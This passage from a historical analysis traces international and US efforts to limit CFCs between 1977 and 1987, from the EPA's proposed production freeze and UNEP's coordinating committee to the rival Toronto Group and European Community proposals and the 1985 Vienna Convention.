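Without new controls, growth in other uses would eventually have exceeded any saving from sprays. The European Commission calculated that if aerosol sales stayed at their 1983 level and other uses grew by 3 per cent a year, output would reach 1,800 kt before 2030, nearly three times the 1983 figure. With the same growth in other uses, eliminating sprays would have delayed this by only about four years. The arithmetic is correct, though the Commission was arguing for its own production cap at the time.

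### The 1977 Clean Air Act amendments

The United States already had a law that could have covered these uses. Before 1977, the Clean Air Act was a poor fit for CFCs because it worked mainly through limits on pollution in the air people breathe, which states had to meet by set dates. The EPA considered using the Act's emergency powers but rejected them because a judge would first have had to decide whether the evidence was strong enough, and because the powers covered threats to health but not to the environment.

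Congress solved this with amendments written for the stratosphere. The amendments required the EPA to study everything that might affect ozone and to report by August 1979. The head of the agency then had to propose rules for any substance or activity that, in his judgment, "may reasonably be anticipated" to affect the stratosphere in a way that endangered public health or welfare. He had to consider feasibility and cost, but did not have to show that harm had occurred. Nangle considers this test easier to meet than the "unreasonable risk" test in TSCA, the law the EPA had used against sprays.

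The amendments also required the President to seek international agreements consistent with the American rules. But the duty to regulate depended on one official's judgment, so an administration that found the science unconvincing could go a long time without regulating.

### The EPA's plan for a freeze

By 1980 the EPA had two new reasons to act. The Academy had raised its estimate of eventual ozone loss to 16.5 per cent, and the RAND Corporation, a research institute working for the agency, had studied the market for CFCs in uses other than sprays. RAND expected American production to grow by 7 per cent a year and double by 1990, with foams and solvents growing fastest.

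On 7 October 1980 the EPA published an advance notice of proposed rulemaking, which an agency uses to ask for comments before drafting a rule. In it, the EPA weighed three options: waiting, freezing CFC production at its current level, and cutting it substantially. Rabin, a law professor who had worked at the agency while it was studying the problem, gives a detailed account in *EPA Regulation of Chlorofluorocarbons*.

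The EPA rejected waiting because it would suggest to other countries and to American companies that the government was not really worried. It rejected large cuts because they would achieve little if other countries did not act. The agency calculated that if the United States alone cut its emissions by 70 per cent at once, the eventual ozone loss would be 26 per cent instead of 32, assuming that emissions stayed at their projected 1990 level. Foreign producers might even conclude that the Americans had dealt with the problem for them. The agency therefore preferred a freeze, with cuts to follow when other producing countries took similar steps.

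To enforce the freeze, the EPA leaned towards a system of marketable permits:

1. The agency would set a national limit on CFCs.
2. It would issue permits that added up to the limit, measured by the chlorine content of each gas.
3. Companies that used CFCs could buy and sell the permits.
4. The EPA would check compliance mainly through the sales records of the five American producers.

A company that could cheaply recover its solvent would sell its spare permits to another company, such as a maker of air conditioners, that had no good alternative. The agency would not need to decide which uses were essential, as it had done for sprays, and any use could grow only if another shrank.

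Equipment standards would have been more familiar than permits, but RAND found that they would only slow the growth, because they could do nothing about car air conditioners or building insulation with the technology then available. They would also cost about twice as much as permits for a comparable reduction. A second RAND study, *Technical Options for Reducing Chlorofluorocarbon Emissions* (Mooz, Dole and colleagues, 1982), examined about 100 ways of reducing emissions and found only nine that industry could adopt without serious economic effects nationwide. Banning more products one at a time had a similar drawback. A workshop paper published by UNEP (1986) concluded that controls on particular uses would inevitably lead to inefficient use of CFCs.

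### Why the freeze failed

The freeze would have cost the country little, but companies that used CFCs would have paid much more. In *Economic Impact Assessment of a Chlorofluorocarbon Production Cap*, written for RAND, Palmer and Quinn (1981) estimated that holding production at the 1980 level would cost the American economy $275 million to $342 million between 1980 and 1990. Scarcity would also raise CFC prices, and the extra money that users and their customers paid to other parts of the economy could be up to 12 times as large, or roughly $4 billion. As many as 2,000 people might lose their jobs, mostly in foam packaging. Unlike the aerosol ban, which had saved shoppers money, the freeze would have raised costs in industries from car making to electronics.

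Rabin reports that chemical companies again wanted the government to wait, this time until someone had measured a significant loss of ozone. DuPont and other producers joined the companies that bought CFCs in a new lobby, the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy.

Maxwell and Briscoe doubt that the lobby was needed. Newspapers and the public had lost interest once CFCs disappeared from American sprays, and the Reagan administration, which took office in January 1981, had little sympathy for more regulation. Estimates of eventual ozone loss were also falling, which weakened the scientific case for urgency.

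CFC sales at first grew more slowly than forecast. RAND had projected 7 per cent annual growth for the United States, and the EPA expected about 9 per cent abroad. But between 1980 and 1983 the reporting companies' sales for non-aerosol uses grew by only about 3 per cent a year, and their total output was barely higher in 1983 than in 1980.

In 1983 the EPA told Congress that there were significant gaps in scientific knowledge of CFCs and ozone, and that it had no immediate plans to regulate further. The reporting companies sold 16 per cent more CFC-11 and CFC-12 in 1984 than in 1982. The NRDC sued over the EPA's 1980 notice in 1984. The EPA formally withdrew the notice in January 1986 and replaced it with a programme of research and international workshops.

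## The 1977 World Plan of Action and the first intergovernmental meetings

National rules could not stop CFC use from growing in other countries, and some governments saw early on that they would need an international agreement. In March 1977 they agreed on a joint research programme. At separate meetings over the next three years, the main producing countries agreed that emissions should fall, but did not set an amount or a deadline. UNEP's governing body did not decide to start work on a treaty until May 1981.

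### The Washington meeting of March 1977

In April 1976 UNEP's Governing Council, the group of governments that supervises the programme, asked for a meeting on the ozone layer. The meeting was to review the science, identify current research, divide up further work and arrange for the collection of commercial data. The request did not mention limits on CFCs.

Experts from 32 countries met in Washington from 1 to 9 March 1977. *The Ozone Layer* (Biswas, 1979), the published proceedings, lists the participants. About half the delegations consisted only of diplomats already stationed in the United States, which suggests those governments did not expect to commit to much. Japan, a CFC producer, is not listed. The West German delegation included a chemist from the chemical company Hoechst, and the British one included the manager of ICI's environmental section.

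The World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the UN's weather agency, contributed an 80-page survey of the science with research proposals, according to NOAA's *Plan of Action on the Ozone Layer*, a history that UNEP and the WMO published in 1995. The meeting then adopted a World Plan of Action with 21 items. Seven were about the atmosphere, twelve were about the effects of ozone loss on people, other living things and the climate, and two were about economics.

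UNEP's *World Plan of Action on the Ozone Layer* (1981) reprints the 1977 text, which names a lead agency for each item. The WMO led the atmospheric work, such as building a network accurate enough to detect small long-term changes in ozone. The World Health Organization led on skin cancer and other health effects, and the Food and Agriculture Organization on crops, plankton and ecosystems. UNEP led on production and emission data, with help from the International Chamber of Commerce and others. UNEP also had a "broad coordinating and catalytic role", which meant circulating information, arranging reviews and pointing out gaps. Countries paid for their own research.

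This plan was easy to accept because it required no cuts in production or use. A government that doubted the Molina–Rowland hypothesis had as much reason to want better measurements as one that believed it. The experts largely agreed that continuing CFC emissions at the 1973 level or above were "a matter of concern". But according to the European Commission, they did not discuss controls at the meeting, although they thought the possible methods and their consequences should be investigated.

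The 1995 history says that the United States, Canada, Norway and Sweden soon began phasing out CFC sprays "in the same spirit" as the plan. The plan cannot have caused the American phase-out, at least, because the American agencies had announced their intentions by early December 1976, three months before the meeting.

### How the Coordinating Committee worked

The Governing Council set up the Coordinating Committee on the Ozone Layer in May 1977 to review progress on the plan, and the committee first met in Geneva that November. It was open to the agencies and non-governmental organizations taking part in the plan, and to countries with major research programmes. In practice this favoured the countries that made CFCs, because they also did most of the research. No developing country attended the third session, in Paris in November 1979, and of the 11 countries that did, only Norway had no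 CFC industry.

The American Chemical Manufacturers Association sat on the Committee alongside the governments. At the fourth session, in Bilthoven, the Netherlands, in November 1980, its representatives came from ICI and DuPont's Freon laboratory. The ICI representative had been on the British delegation in Washington in 1977. Hoechst's chemist again came with the West Germans.

UNEP's *Report of the Fourth Session* (1980) describes the procedure. Members first presented their recent research. A UNEP consultant had drafted an assessment of the ozone problem, but the Committee preferred to write its own, as it had in earlier years. Three working groups prepared sections, and the full Committee adopted a text by consensus. The manufacturers presumably had some influence on the wording, but this also made it harder for them to dismiss the result.

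Most national reports dealt with topics such as balloon flights and reaction rates. In its 1980 report, Denmark said it was wary of simply banning CFC sprays because the substitutes might be a health risk. It planned instead to list permitted propellants and solvents, and was testing candidates.

The Committee could not calculate future ozone loss without knowing how much CFC companies made. The data reached it in three steps:

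1. Companies reported their output to the manufacturers' association.
2. The association added an estimate for countries that did not report, about 8 per cent of the world total, and calculated how much gas had escaped.
3. It gave the results to the Committee, and UNEP published them in its ozone bulletin.

The association estimated that these figures were accurate to within 5 per cent. In 1980 it raised its total for 1978 from 709 to 735 kt, which reduced the recorded fall in production since 1974 from 17 to 14 per cent. The correction was within the stated margin but larger than the combined CFC use of Norway, Denmark and Sweden.

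UNEP also tried to get production figures from governments, with little success. In January 1982 it reported that it had written to all of them the previous July and received 20 replies, some without figures. West Germany's competition rules prevented it from disclosing its production capacity. Britain gave the Community's total capacity but said that Community rules protecting commercial interests prevented it from giving a national figure. The Soviet Union did not report to the association, but Soviet scientists sent the Committee a paper that put their country's share of world production at 1.3 per cent for CFC-11 and 4.8 per cent for CFC-12.

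The best independent check came from five atmospheric measuring stations that scientists had set up by 1981, far from any large source of CFCs. If the gases were building up much faster or slower than the reported releases implied, either the production data or the chemistry was wrong. Nobody was collecting worldwide production figures for other chemicals that destroy ozone, such as the solvent methyl chloroform.

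### What the yearly reviews concluded

In 1978 and 1979 the Committee predicted an eventual ozone loss of about 15 per cent if CFC releases continued at the current rate. In 1980 it lowered the figure to about 10 per cent, mainly because of the new hydroxyl measurements.

The Committee also asked whether anyone could yet observe the loss. In 1979 UNEP reported that, according to the models, ozone should already have fallen by about 2 per cent, but that the monitoring network could not detect a human effect smaller than 3 to 6 per cent. A year later the expected loss to date had dropped to about 1 per cent, and the detection limit had not changed. By October 1981 better statistics had lowered the limit to 2 per cent, or perhaps 4 per cent allowing for weather effects that the statistics might have missed. UNEP's *An Environmental Assessment of Ozone Layer Depletion and its Impact* (1981) still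 found no significant trend.

The detection limit fell, but so did the loss that scientists were trying to detect. A government that insisted on seeing a loss before it acted could therefore expect to wait for years, however well the research went. The Dutch environment minister, L. Ginjaar, made this point when he opened the Bilthoven session. His country produced CFCs and so had a stake in the matter. He told the Committee that it was unrealistic to expect indisputable evidence soon, and that governments should instead ask scientists to assess the risk.

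### Three meetings on regulation

The United States wanted to discuss limits as well as research. In October 1976, EPA head Russell Train asked the other NATO countries to join the United States in phasing out non-essential CFC sprays. *Statement at a Public Meeting on Chlorofluorocarbons* (Train, 1976) also mentioned the idea of an international convention, more than four years before UNEP decided to draft one.

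The EPA invited the major producing and consuming countries to Washington on 26–28 April 1977 to discuss regulation. The countries concluded there was "no easy answer" to whether they needed to regulate. Most thought there was cause for concern but wanted more research, and they suggested revisiting the problem in the second half of 1978. The American agencies did not wait and proposed their aerosol ban two weeks later.

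Fourteen countries, including the host, met in West Germany from 6 to 8 December 1978. Accounts differ about the city, but UNEP and the European Commission, which both took part, name Munich. The countries unanimously recommended a global reduction in CFC releases "as a precautionary measure". The text, which the European Commission reproduced, called for a "significant reduction" from the 1975 level "in the next few years" and asked governments to harmonize their measures to avoid barriers to trade.

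The Munich conference came when predicted ozone loss was close to its highest, and it went much further than the one in Washington. Governments that had found no easy answer 20 months earlier now accepted that emissions should fall, even though no one had yet observed any loss. But each government could decide for itself what counted as a significant reduction. The conference still led to the Community's 30 per cent cut in CFC use in aerosols and to UNEP's first survey of national CFC production.

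At a meeting in Oslo on 14–16 April 1980, the United States announced that it would propose a ceiling on its own CFC production at the 1979 level, about 551 million pounds (250 kt). That ceiling would have covered less than a third of 1977 world production, which Blum (1980), in *Statement at International Meeting on Chlorofluorocarbons*, put at 1,927 million pounds (874 kt). Blum, the EPA's deputy head, called for "rapid, parallel actions" by all producing nations.

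The other countries agreed to work towards comparable goals "through whatever means are available". This wording allowed the Community to keep its capacity cap, adopted three weeks earlier. Canada welcomed the American plan and promised to consider something similar. But the United States, which had asked for parallel action, did not carry out its own part, as the EPA never got beyond its notice of October 1980.

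Blum also said in her speech that Norway had already banned CFC propellants and that Canada's ban would take effect in May 1980, later than the "late 1970s" that Elrifi gives. Her dates may not be entirely reliable, since she put the Community's aerosol deadline six months too early.

### UNEP's decisions of 1980 and 1981

Less than two weeks after Oslo, the Governing Council took up limits for the first time. Decision 8/7B of 29 April 1980, reprinted by UNEP (1981), made two recommendations about CFC-11 and CFC-12:

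- governments, especially those of countries with high use, should achieve "significant reductions in use";
- production capacity should not increase.

The first recommendation matched the American approach, and the second matched the European one. The Council did not choose between them or set any figures or dates, and its recommendations were not binding. The United States had already cut its CFC use, and the Community had adopted an aerosol cut and a capacity cap, so both sides could support the decision without doing anything new.

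The Council also asked UNEP's executive director how to speed up international cooperation, and he put the question to governments that July. Many called for more research, and several thought a convention would be appropriate.

On 26 May 1981, in decision 9/13B, the Council set up a working group of legal and technical experts to begin drafting a "global framework convention". A framework convention sets out general duties and leaves the details to later agreements. This one would cover monitoring, research and "economically feasible technologies to limit and gradually reduce emissions".

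The Community's member states sponsored this decision, according to the European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(1981)734* (1981). These governments had resisted deeper cuts, but a convention of this kind did not threaten the capacity cap. The Commission proposed to negotiate on the same subjects, provided the result was consistent with Community policy. It also wanted the Community to be able to join the convention in its own right.

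### Did the research help governments to wait?

The research programme made waiting easier to defend. In April 1977 governments postponed the question of regulation until they had results, but the results kept raising new questions. The Committee made 15 recommendations for further work in 1979 and 25 in 1980. In 1979 the British government reported to it that the uncertainties had grown since 1976. When the estimates fell, the European Commission cited the Committee's figures as grounds for not changing its policy.

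Governments could act while the research continued. The United States and Sweden banned CFC sprays while taking part in the programme. In 1979 the Committee encouraged governments to make "as large a reduction as seems possible". In 1980 the Community's representative suggested limiting the discussion of decision 8/7B to scientific matters, but the Committee endorsed the decision and commended it to policy makers. The Governing Council voted to begin work on a treaty even after the predicted ozone loss had fallen from 15 to 10 per cent. The governments that held back had industries to protect, and would probably have found another reason to delay if the science had been more settled.

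The programme gave later negotiators more reliable ozone measurements, a yearly series of production data, and an assessment that scientists from both sides of the dispute had approved. By 1981 scientists had upgraded or recalibrated about 50 of the main ground instruments for measuring ozone, some of which had been off by more than 7 per cent. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(1982)307* (1982) used the Committee's latest conclusions as its account of the science, so the Community was not arguing from a rival set of findings.

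The programme was much weaker on the cost of limits. The World Plan had called for better ways to compare the costs and benefits of controls. But the Committee told the treaty drafters in UNEP's *Contribution of the Co-ordinating Committee on the Ozone Layer* (1981) that it had done no work on the economic effects of different controls or on technology for reducing emissions. It could offer only separate studies by member countries and the Community. When the drafters first met, in Stockholm in January 1982, their views ranged from prohibiting CFCs to having no convention, as Bojkov (1982) reports in *Ad Hoc Working Group of Legal and Technical Experts*.

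## Why the treaty talks produced no limits in 1985

UNEP's working group of legal and technical experts met seven times between January 1982 and January 1985. It produced an almost complete treaty on research and cooperation, along with two incompatible proposals for limiting CFCs. In March 1985 governments adopted the treaty without either proposal. Each side had proposed roughly what it had already done at home, so either proposal would have put most of the new costs on the side that had not proposed it.

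### From Stockholm to the first proposed controls

Experts from 24 countries came to the opening session in Stockholm. They had a draft from the Nordic countries, printed in UNEP's *Draft International Convention for the Protection of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (1982). The draft would have required members to "limit, reduce and prevent" activities likely to harm the ozone layer, but set no limit on any chemical.

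The experts agreed that precaution was necessary but disagreed about what it meant. According to UNEP's *Report of the Ad Hoc Working Group of Legal and Technical Experts* (1982), some wanted early international regulation, while others thought cooperation should mainly improve the science. They settled on a general convention, with any controls in annexes or protocols. Many also wanted amendments to require consensus. One pointed out that under a two-thirds rule, countries that made no CFCs could amend the treaty against the wishes of every country that made them.

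In December 1982 the group argued at length over how much proof the treaty should demand. One delegation wanted measures to rest on "clear scientific and technical evidence". Another replied that governments were acting on a prediction, which was not the same as evidence. The group compromised by replacing "evidence" with the weaker word "considerations", as UNEP's *Report of the Working Group* (1983) on that session records, and the final treaty kept the change.

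Finland, Norway and Sweden first proposed controls in April 1983. Their annex, printed in UNEP's *Report of the Working Group* (1983) on the April session, would have ended all but essential uses of CFC-11 and CFC-12 in spray cans. Each country would choose its own deadline and decide which uses were essential. For foams, refrigeration and solvents, countries would only have to use the best practicable technology to limit emissions.

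The Swedish expert admitted that growth in other uses might outweigh the savings from sprays, but said that substitutes for those uses would take considerable time. Several experts welcomed the proposal's purpose. Others thought it too strict or premature, and a Japanese expert saw no scientific case for international regulation. The proposal came at a poor time, because UNEP's scientific committee had just lowered its estimate of eventual ozone loss to 3 to 5 per cent.

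Negotiators also disagreed about whether the proposal should be an annex, which would bind every member of the convention, or a protocol, which would bind only the countries that joined it. In October 1983 the sponsors agreed to treat their text as a protocol. UNEP's *Report of the Working Group* (1983) records that the United States announced its support for a protocol on non-essential aerosol uses at the same session. The Reagan administration had no plans for further CFC rules at home, and such a protocol would not require any.

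### How the Toronto Group formed

Delegates at the next session, in Vienna in January 1984, split about evenly over whether a protocol was premature. Chile and five Community members (Britain, France, Greece, Italy and West Germany) proposed instead that governments consider further precautions and encourage a code of conduct for companies, and that UNEP's scientific committee report on the chemicals within three or five years. UNEP's *Report of the Working Group* (1984) reprints the proposal.

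West Germany's name on this list is surprising, because it had pressed the Community for deeper aerosol cuts in 1978. Denmark, Belgium and the Netherlands did not sponsor the text, so the Community was not yet united.

The group nevertheless produced a new draft with three versions of the control article. One version, in UNEP's *Second Revised Draft Protocol* (1984), let each country choose either to eliminate non-essential CFC sprays or to cut aerosol use by 30 per cent from its peak. The Community had already made the 30 per cent cut. A protocol on these terms would have been easy to sign and would have changed very little.

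By October 1984 the countries that wanted stronger controls were working together. Canada, Finland, Norway, Sweden and the United States submitted a joint draft and became known as the Toronto Group, after the city where they had met to coordinate their position. By January 1985 their proposal had six sponsors. The group still let countries choose among options but removed the 30 per cent one, so the smallest aerosol cut was now 70 per cent.

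Most speakers in October preferred the joint draft as a basis for discussion, according to UNEP's *Report of the Working Group on Its Work at the First Part* (1984). One expert doubted that a protocol was necessary, because an American study had found that switching to other propellants saved money, so the market might reduce CFC use by itself. Others answered that markets did not work so automatically. The sales record supports them, because worldwide spray sales had stopped falling after 1982 even though the cheaper propellants were widely available.

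### The two proposals side by side

UNEP's *Final Report of the Ad Hoc Working Group* (1985) contains both texts as they stood in January 1985. A country joining the Toronto Group's text would pick one of four options.

| Proposal | CFCs in aerosols | Production capacity | Other uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toronto option 1 | 80% below peak within four years | no limit | no limit |
| Toronto option 2 | ban within four years, except essential uses | no limit | no limit |
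| Toronto option 3 | 70% below peak within four years | frozen | no limit |
| Toronto option 4 | no separate limit | no limit | total CFC use 20% below peak within four years |
| Community | 30% below 1976 within two years | frozen | cooperation to reduce losses |

The deadlines ran from the date the protocol took effect for each country. Options 1 and 3 had an interim target of 40 per cent after two years, and the first three options extended to exports after six years. The Toronto Group's limits applied to all CFCs without hydrogen, while the Community's applied only to CFC-11 and CFC-12. The Community also exempted developing countries' use of these two gases for vital needs.

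Option 3 looks like an attempt at a compromise, since it combined a deep aerosol cut with the Community's own capacity freeze. Only Option 4 limited a country's total CFC use. One expert preferred it for that reason and suggested adapting it to let developing countries' total use rise somewhat.

### Who would have had to change

The United States had cut its aerosol use by about 95 per cent, so it already met the aerosol requirements of options 1 and 3 and had a ban much like the one in option 2. The American expert openly presented this as an advantage of the menu, which would "reward past action" by governments. The Community asked for a 30 per cent aerosol cut, when its own sales were already 35 per cent below the 1976 level, and for the capacity freeze it had adopted in 1980.

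The Toronto Group's text would have required large cuts from the Community. If 1976 was its peak year, option 1 would have required it to cut its 1984 aerosol sales by a further 69 per cent, and option 3 by 54 per cent. Option 2 would have required it to eliminate nearly all of its CFC sprays.

Option 4 was less demanding at first. If only CFC-11 and CFC-12 had counted, the Community would have had to cut its total use by about 10 per cent from the 1984 level. The option also covered CFC-113 and CFC-114, whose output in the Community had more than doubled since 1976, so the required cut was probably closer to 20 per cent. The Community could have made the whole cut in aerosols. But the ceiling was permanent, so each year's growth in foam and refrigeration would have required another cut elsewhere.

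The Community's text would have required new regulation in the United States and Canada, which had no limits on CFC production. It would eventually have restricted the use of CFCs in car air conditioners, insulation and electronics, where substitutes were expensive or did not exist. Its freeze on production capacity would have left the Nordic countries, which made no CFCs, dependent on foreign producers indefinitely.

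These burdens were unequal in the short run. The Toronto Group asked European companies to give up sales within two years. The Community asked very little of anyone at first, because a third of its own plants' capacity was idle and North American producers had spare capacity too. The Community correctly complained that its opponents would make no effort to limit production, but a freeze at existing capacity would not have made them do so for many years.

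The Commission had little freedom to bargain, because every member state, including Britain and France, had to agree to any change in Community policy.

### Did an aerosol cut or a capacity cap offer more?

On 27 February 1985, three weeks before the Vienna conference, the European Commission circulated a paper attacking the Toronto Group's proposal as "a multi-option to disaster". Its main evidence was a projection that CFC output would reach 1,800 kt before 2030 if spray sales stayed at their 1983 level and other uses grew by 3 per cent a year. The Commission claimed that what happened to sprays would make little difference in the long run.

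The calculation is easy to repeat. In 1983 the reporting companies sold 212 kt for aerosols and 433 kt for everything else. Output reaches 1,800 kt when:

433 × 1.03ⁿ + 212 = 1,800, so n ≈ 44 years, or 2027

If aerosol sales instead returned to their 1976 level of 432 kt, output would reach 1,800 kt in about 2022. If they fell to zero, it would reach that level in about 2031. The whole range of aerosol policies therefore shifts the date by nine years. The assumed 3 per cent growth was also well below the rate since 1976.

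The Commission found gaps between the options as well. A country that chose option 3 would freeze its own capacity but could import unlimited CFCs for foam and refrigeration. A country that chose option 4 would limit its own use but could make unlimited amounts for export, and countries under options 1 and 2 could buy those exports for any use except sprays. If members chose different options, the treaty would not stop their combined output from growing.

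The danger depends largely on how much CFC has accumulated in the air, so annual output is a poor measure of it. In the Commission's scenario, sprays would account for about a fifth of all CFCs sold between 1984 and 2027. Ending their use would have prevented substantial pollution, even though annual output would still have climbed steeply afterwards.

The American expert told the working group in January that the cap was so far above current production that irreparable damage might occur before it took effect. He added that once it did, countries would have to restrict the uses that were hardest to replace. The Community's expert replied that the cap was still low enough to prevent a catastrophe and that governments could manage any later restrictions in an orderly way.

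The Commission's figures can be used to test this. The Commission thought that a cap on the same lines could safely allow world output of about 1,000 kt. With other uses growing at 3 per cent, output would not have reached that level until about 2003, and until then the cap would not have reduced it. Cutting the remaining spray sales by 80 per cent from 1989 would have kept roughly 2,400 kt of CFCs off the market by 2003. The cap would not have matched the spray cut's total reductions until about 2023. After that, the cap would have been much the better policy, because its annual reductions would have kept growing while those from the spray cut stayed the same.

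Both criticisms were therefore reasonable, because an aerosol cut would have done more for the next few decades, but only a limit on total output could deal with long-term growth. The Toronto Group partly conceded the point about growth by describing its proposal as a first step that governments would have to review. The two measures were also compatible, as option 3 showed. Combining a deep aerosol cut with a much tighter cap would have answered the main objection to each.

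Both sides used the latest science to support their positions. In October 1984 Robert Watson, who had chaired the group's technical discussions, explained that ozone loss might not rise in proportion to chlorine. Models predicted a loss of more than 10 per cent once chlorine reached a certain concentration. If methane and other gases kept increasing, chlorine would reach that threshold only with sustained CFC growth of more than 3 per cent a year. The Americans cited the risk of a sudden decline in ozone as a reason to cut emissions at once, while the Community cited it as a reason to cap production. The Community had the stronger argument on this point, because a temporary drop in emissions would only delay reaching the threshold.

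The Community's argument was weaker when it used the same models for reassurance. Its expert said that CFC production would have to rise sevenfold to cause a 3.5 per cent loss of ozone. Another expert objected that this depended on methane continuing to increase, for which scientists had only six or seven years of data. In January the observer for the European chemical manufacturers presented model calculations by Brasseur and de Rudder, of a Belgian research institute, which also supported a cap over an aerosol ban. The manufacturers were not neutral, but simple arithmetic leads to the same conclusion about long-term growth.

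Several experts also objected that the cap might guarantee the market to existing producers. Canada's expert warned that a worldwide cap could transfer significant sums from developing countries to producers in rich ones. The Community offered exemptions for vital needs and argued that new substitutes would keep its companies from having a secure market.

### Why the majority could not simply go ahead

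The working group could not choose between the texts, so it sent both to Vienna as alternatives. In principle the Toronto Group did not need the Community's consent, because the draft protocol needed nine ratifications to come into force and already had six sponsors and other sympathizers.

A protocol without the European Community would have left out over 40 per cent of world production. Its members would mostly have been countries that had already made the required cuts, so it would have prevented few emissions. In January, one expert told the group that the biggest producers had to agree and that smaller ones should not try to impose their views. This was a fair description of the bargaining. The Nordic countries could write a proposal and the United States could give it weight, but neither could reduce the use of CFCs in French or British aerosols.

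### What the Vienna Convention required

The conference opened on 18 March 1985 and adopted the Convention on 22 March. The text, reproduced in the Centre for International Law's *1985 Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer* (1985), has two annexes, one on research and observation and one on exchanging information. Members promised to:

- take "appropriate measures" against harmful changes to the ozone layer, within their means and capabilities;
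- cooperate in research and in monitoring the ozone layer;
- exchange scientific, technical and commercial information, including data on CFC production and use, subject to their own rules on confidentiality;
- work together on protocols containing specific controls.

The 1985 treaty set no limit on the production or use of any chemical. The drafters had removed a reference to CFCs from the preamble in January 1984, and the gases appear only in the research annex, on a list that also includes carbon dioxide and methane. The duty to take appropriate measures did not clearly require new laws either. During the drafting, one expert said that a country satisfied with its existing rules would not have to add to them. Another accepted this for the short run but expected members to change their laws later if necessary.

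The Convention also had no compulsory way of settling disputes. Sixteen countries formally regretted this in UNEP's *Declarations made at the time of adoption of the Final Act* (1985). They included Canada, Norway, Sweden and Finland as well as Britain, France and West Germany, so countries on both sides of the argument about CFCs wanted a more enforceable treaty.

The Convention did protect the early bans from one possible challenge by confirming that members could take additional domestic measures as long as these were compatible with their treaty obligations. It also gave governments a permanent conference and a procedure for adopting protocols.

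That procedure would have been slow, because only the conference of the Convention's members could use it, and the conference could not meet until enough countries had ratified the Convention. The Convention did not come into force until September 1988, a year after governments signed the Montreal Protocol.

UNEP's *Vienna Convention Final Act* (1985) lists a separate resolution on a protocol to control chlorofluorocarbons. It asked UNEP to reconvene negotiators without waiting for countries to ratify the convention, and to call a diplomatic conference, if possible in 1987. The new talks were to cover both short-term and long-term controls, so neither side had to abandon its position before they began. The resolution also called for a workshop on future CFC production and the costs and effects of different controls. UNEP's scientific committee had been able to tell the drafters very little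 about these subjects.

The resolution gave the negotiators a task and a deadline, but it did not oblige anyone to accept limits. UNEP's Governing Council followed up on 23 May 1985 with the decision under which UNEP later convened the Montreal conference.

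## What ended the deadlock between 1985 and 1987

When the treaty talks resumed in December 1986, the American delegation had moved from seeking a treaty about aerosol sprays to seeking a freeze on emissions of all the main CFCs, followed by cuts of up to 95 per cent. In the American documents, the more prominent reasons for this change are forecasts of CFC growth and the fear that Congress or the courts would force the United States to act alone. The discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole is the usual explanation, but the EPA left the hole out of its risk assessment.

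### The ozone hole, May 1985

Two months after the Vienna conference, Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported in *Nature* that springtime ozone over Antarctica had fallen by about 40 per cent since the late 1970s. No model had predicted this loss. According to Nangle, NASA satellites had confirmed it by August.

The National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan Climate Hero* (2024), an introduction to declassified documents on the treaty, credits the *Nature* paper with finding that CFCs were to blame. The paper did suggest chlorine as the cause, but scientists took more than two years to settle the question. In October 1986, an expedition found 20 to 50 times more chlorine monoxide over Antarctica than anywhere else in the atmosphere. Chlorine monoxide forms when chlorine reacts with ozone, so the finding was strong evidence that CFCs were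 to blame, but researchers still didn't know which reactions were responsible or how much the polar winds and cold contributed.

In December 1987, three months after governments signed the Protocol, the EPA wrote in a proposed rule that the Antarctic ozone hole "cannot yet serve as a guide for policy decisions" (Federal Register, *Sunshine Act Meetings*, 1987). For its risk assessment, the agency assumed that CFCs had not caused the hole.

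No one had established a worldwide loss of ozone either. Nangle writes that a NASA report found ozone might already have fallen by 4.9 to 9.4 per cent, but the headline of the news story he cites calls the loss "predicted". The main international assessment of 1986 found no significant change in total ozone.

The ozone hole probably did more to change the politics. The OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997) credits it with mobilizing public opinion and helping industry to accept that controls were inevitable. It also weakened confidence in the models the European Community had used to defend its capacity cap, because they had not predicted a 40 per cent loss of ozone over Antarctica.

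### Growth forecasts and the 1986 workshops

CFC production had grown by about 5 per cent a year since 1983. Most earlier estimates of ozone loss assumed constant releases, but in 1986 the EPA and UNEP held workshops on how fast CFC use was likely to grow and what governments could do about it. The EPA's later projections show how much depended on the growth rate:

| Average growth in CFC use | Ozone loss by 2020 | Ozone loss by 2075 |
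|---|---|---|
| about 1.2% a year | 1.9% | 7.0% |
| about 2.7% a year | 3.0% | 39.9% |
| about 3.8% a year | 4.7% | over 50% |

The EPA considered the loss in the middle row most likely. It estimated that this loss would cause about three million extra deaths from the more common skin cancers among Americans then alive or born by 2075. The figures come from a simplified model in which the atmosphere varies only with height, and the largest losses are far greater than any scientists had observed. Still, the figures gave governments a reason to act that did not depend on the cause of the ozone hole.

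Even a freeze would let CFCs accumulate. Stars and Stripes (1987) reported an EPA calculation that production would have to fall by 85 per cent immediately just to hold the amount in the air steady. An aerosol ban could not achieve a cut of that size in the United States, which had already given up nearly all its CFC sprays.

UNEP held its workshop in two parts, in Rome in May 1986 and in Leesburg, Virginia, that September. Experts from 26 countries, including the Soviet Union, China and India, came to Leesburg. Richard Benedick, the State Department official who chaired the meeting and later led the American negotiators, told them they were there to exchange views, not to negotiate.

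Several papers tested the proposals that had divided the Vienna conference. According to UNEP's *Report of the Second Part of the Workshop* (1986), Irving Mintzer of the World Resources Institute calculated when chlorine would reach various concentrations under limits on production and under limits on aerosols and foams. He concluded that neither approach, as he had modelled it, would be enough. The Belgian modeller Guy Brasseur found that adding an aerosol ban to a capacity cap would reduce the ozone loss in 2100 from 4 to 3 per cent. This was a useful improvement, but the results suggested that both sides had proposed measures that were too weak.

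At Leesburg, R.C. Knollys, speaking for European aerosol companies, argued that controls on a single use would work less well in the long run than an overall limit. His members had an obvious interest in that argument, but American economists studying permits for the EPA had reached much the same conclusion. Others at the meeting also discussed the advantages of limiting total use. None of this bound any government, but it gave both sides an alternative to their 1985 proposals.

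### The lawsuit and the 1987 Senate bills

The NRDC sued the EPA in 1984, arguing that the agency's 1980 notice was in effect a finding that CFCs endangered the public, and that the Clean Air Act therefore required the agency to regulate them. In a settlement, the EPA agreed to propose rules by 1 May 1987 or explain why it would not. The parties later extended this deadline to 1 December 1987, with a final decision due by 1 August 1988.

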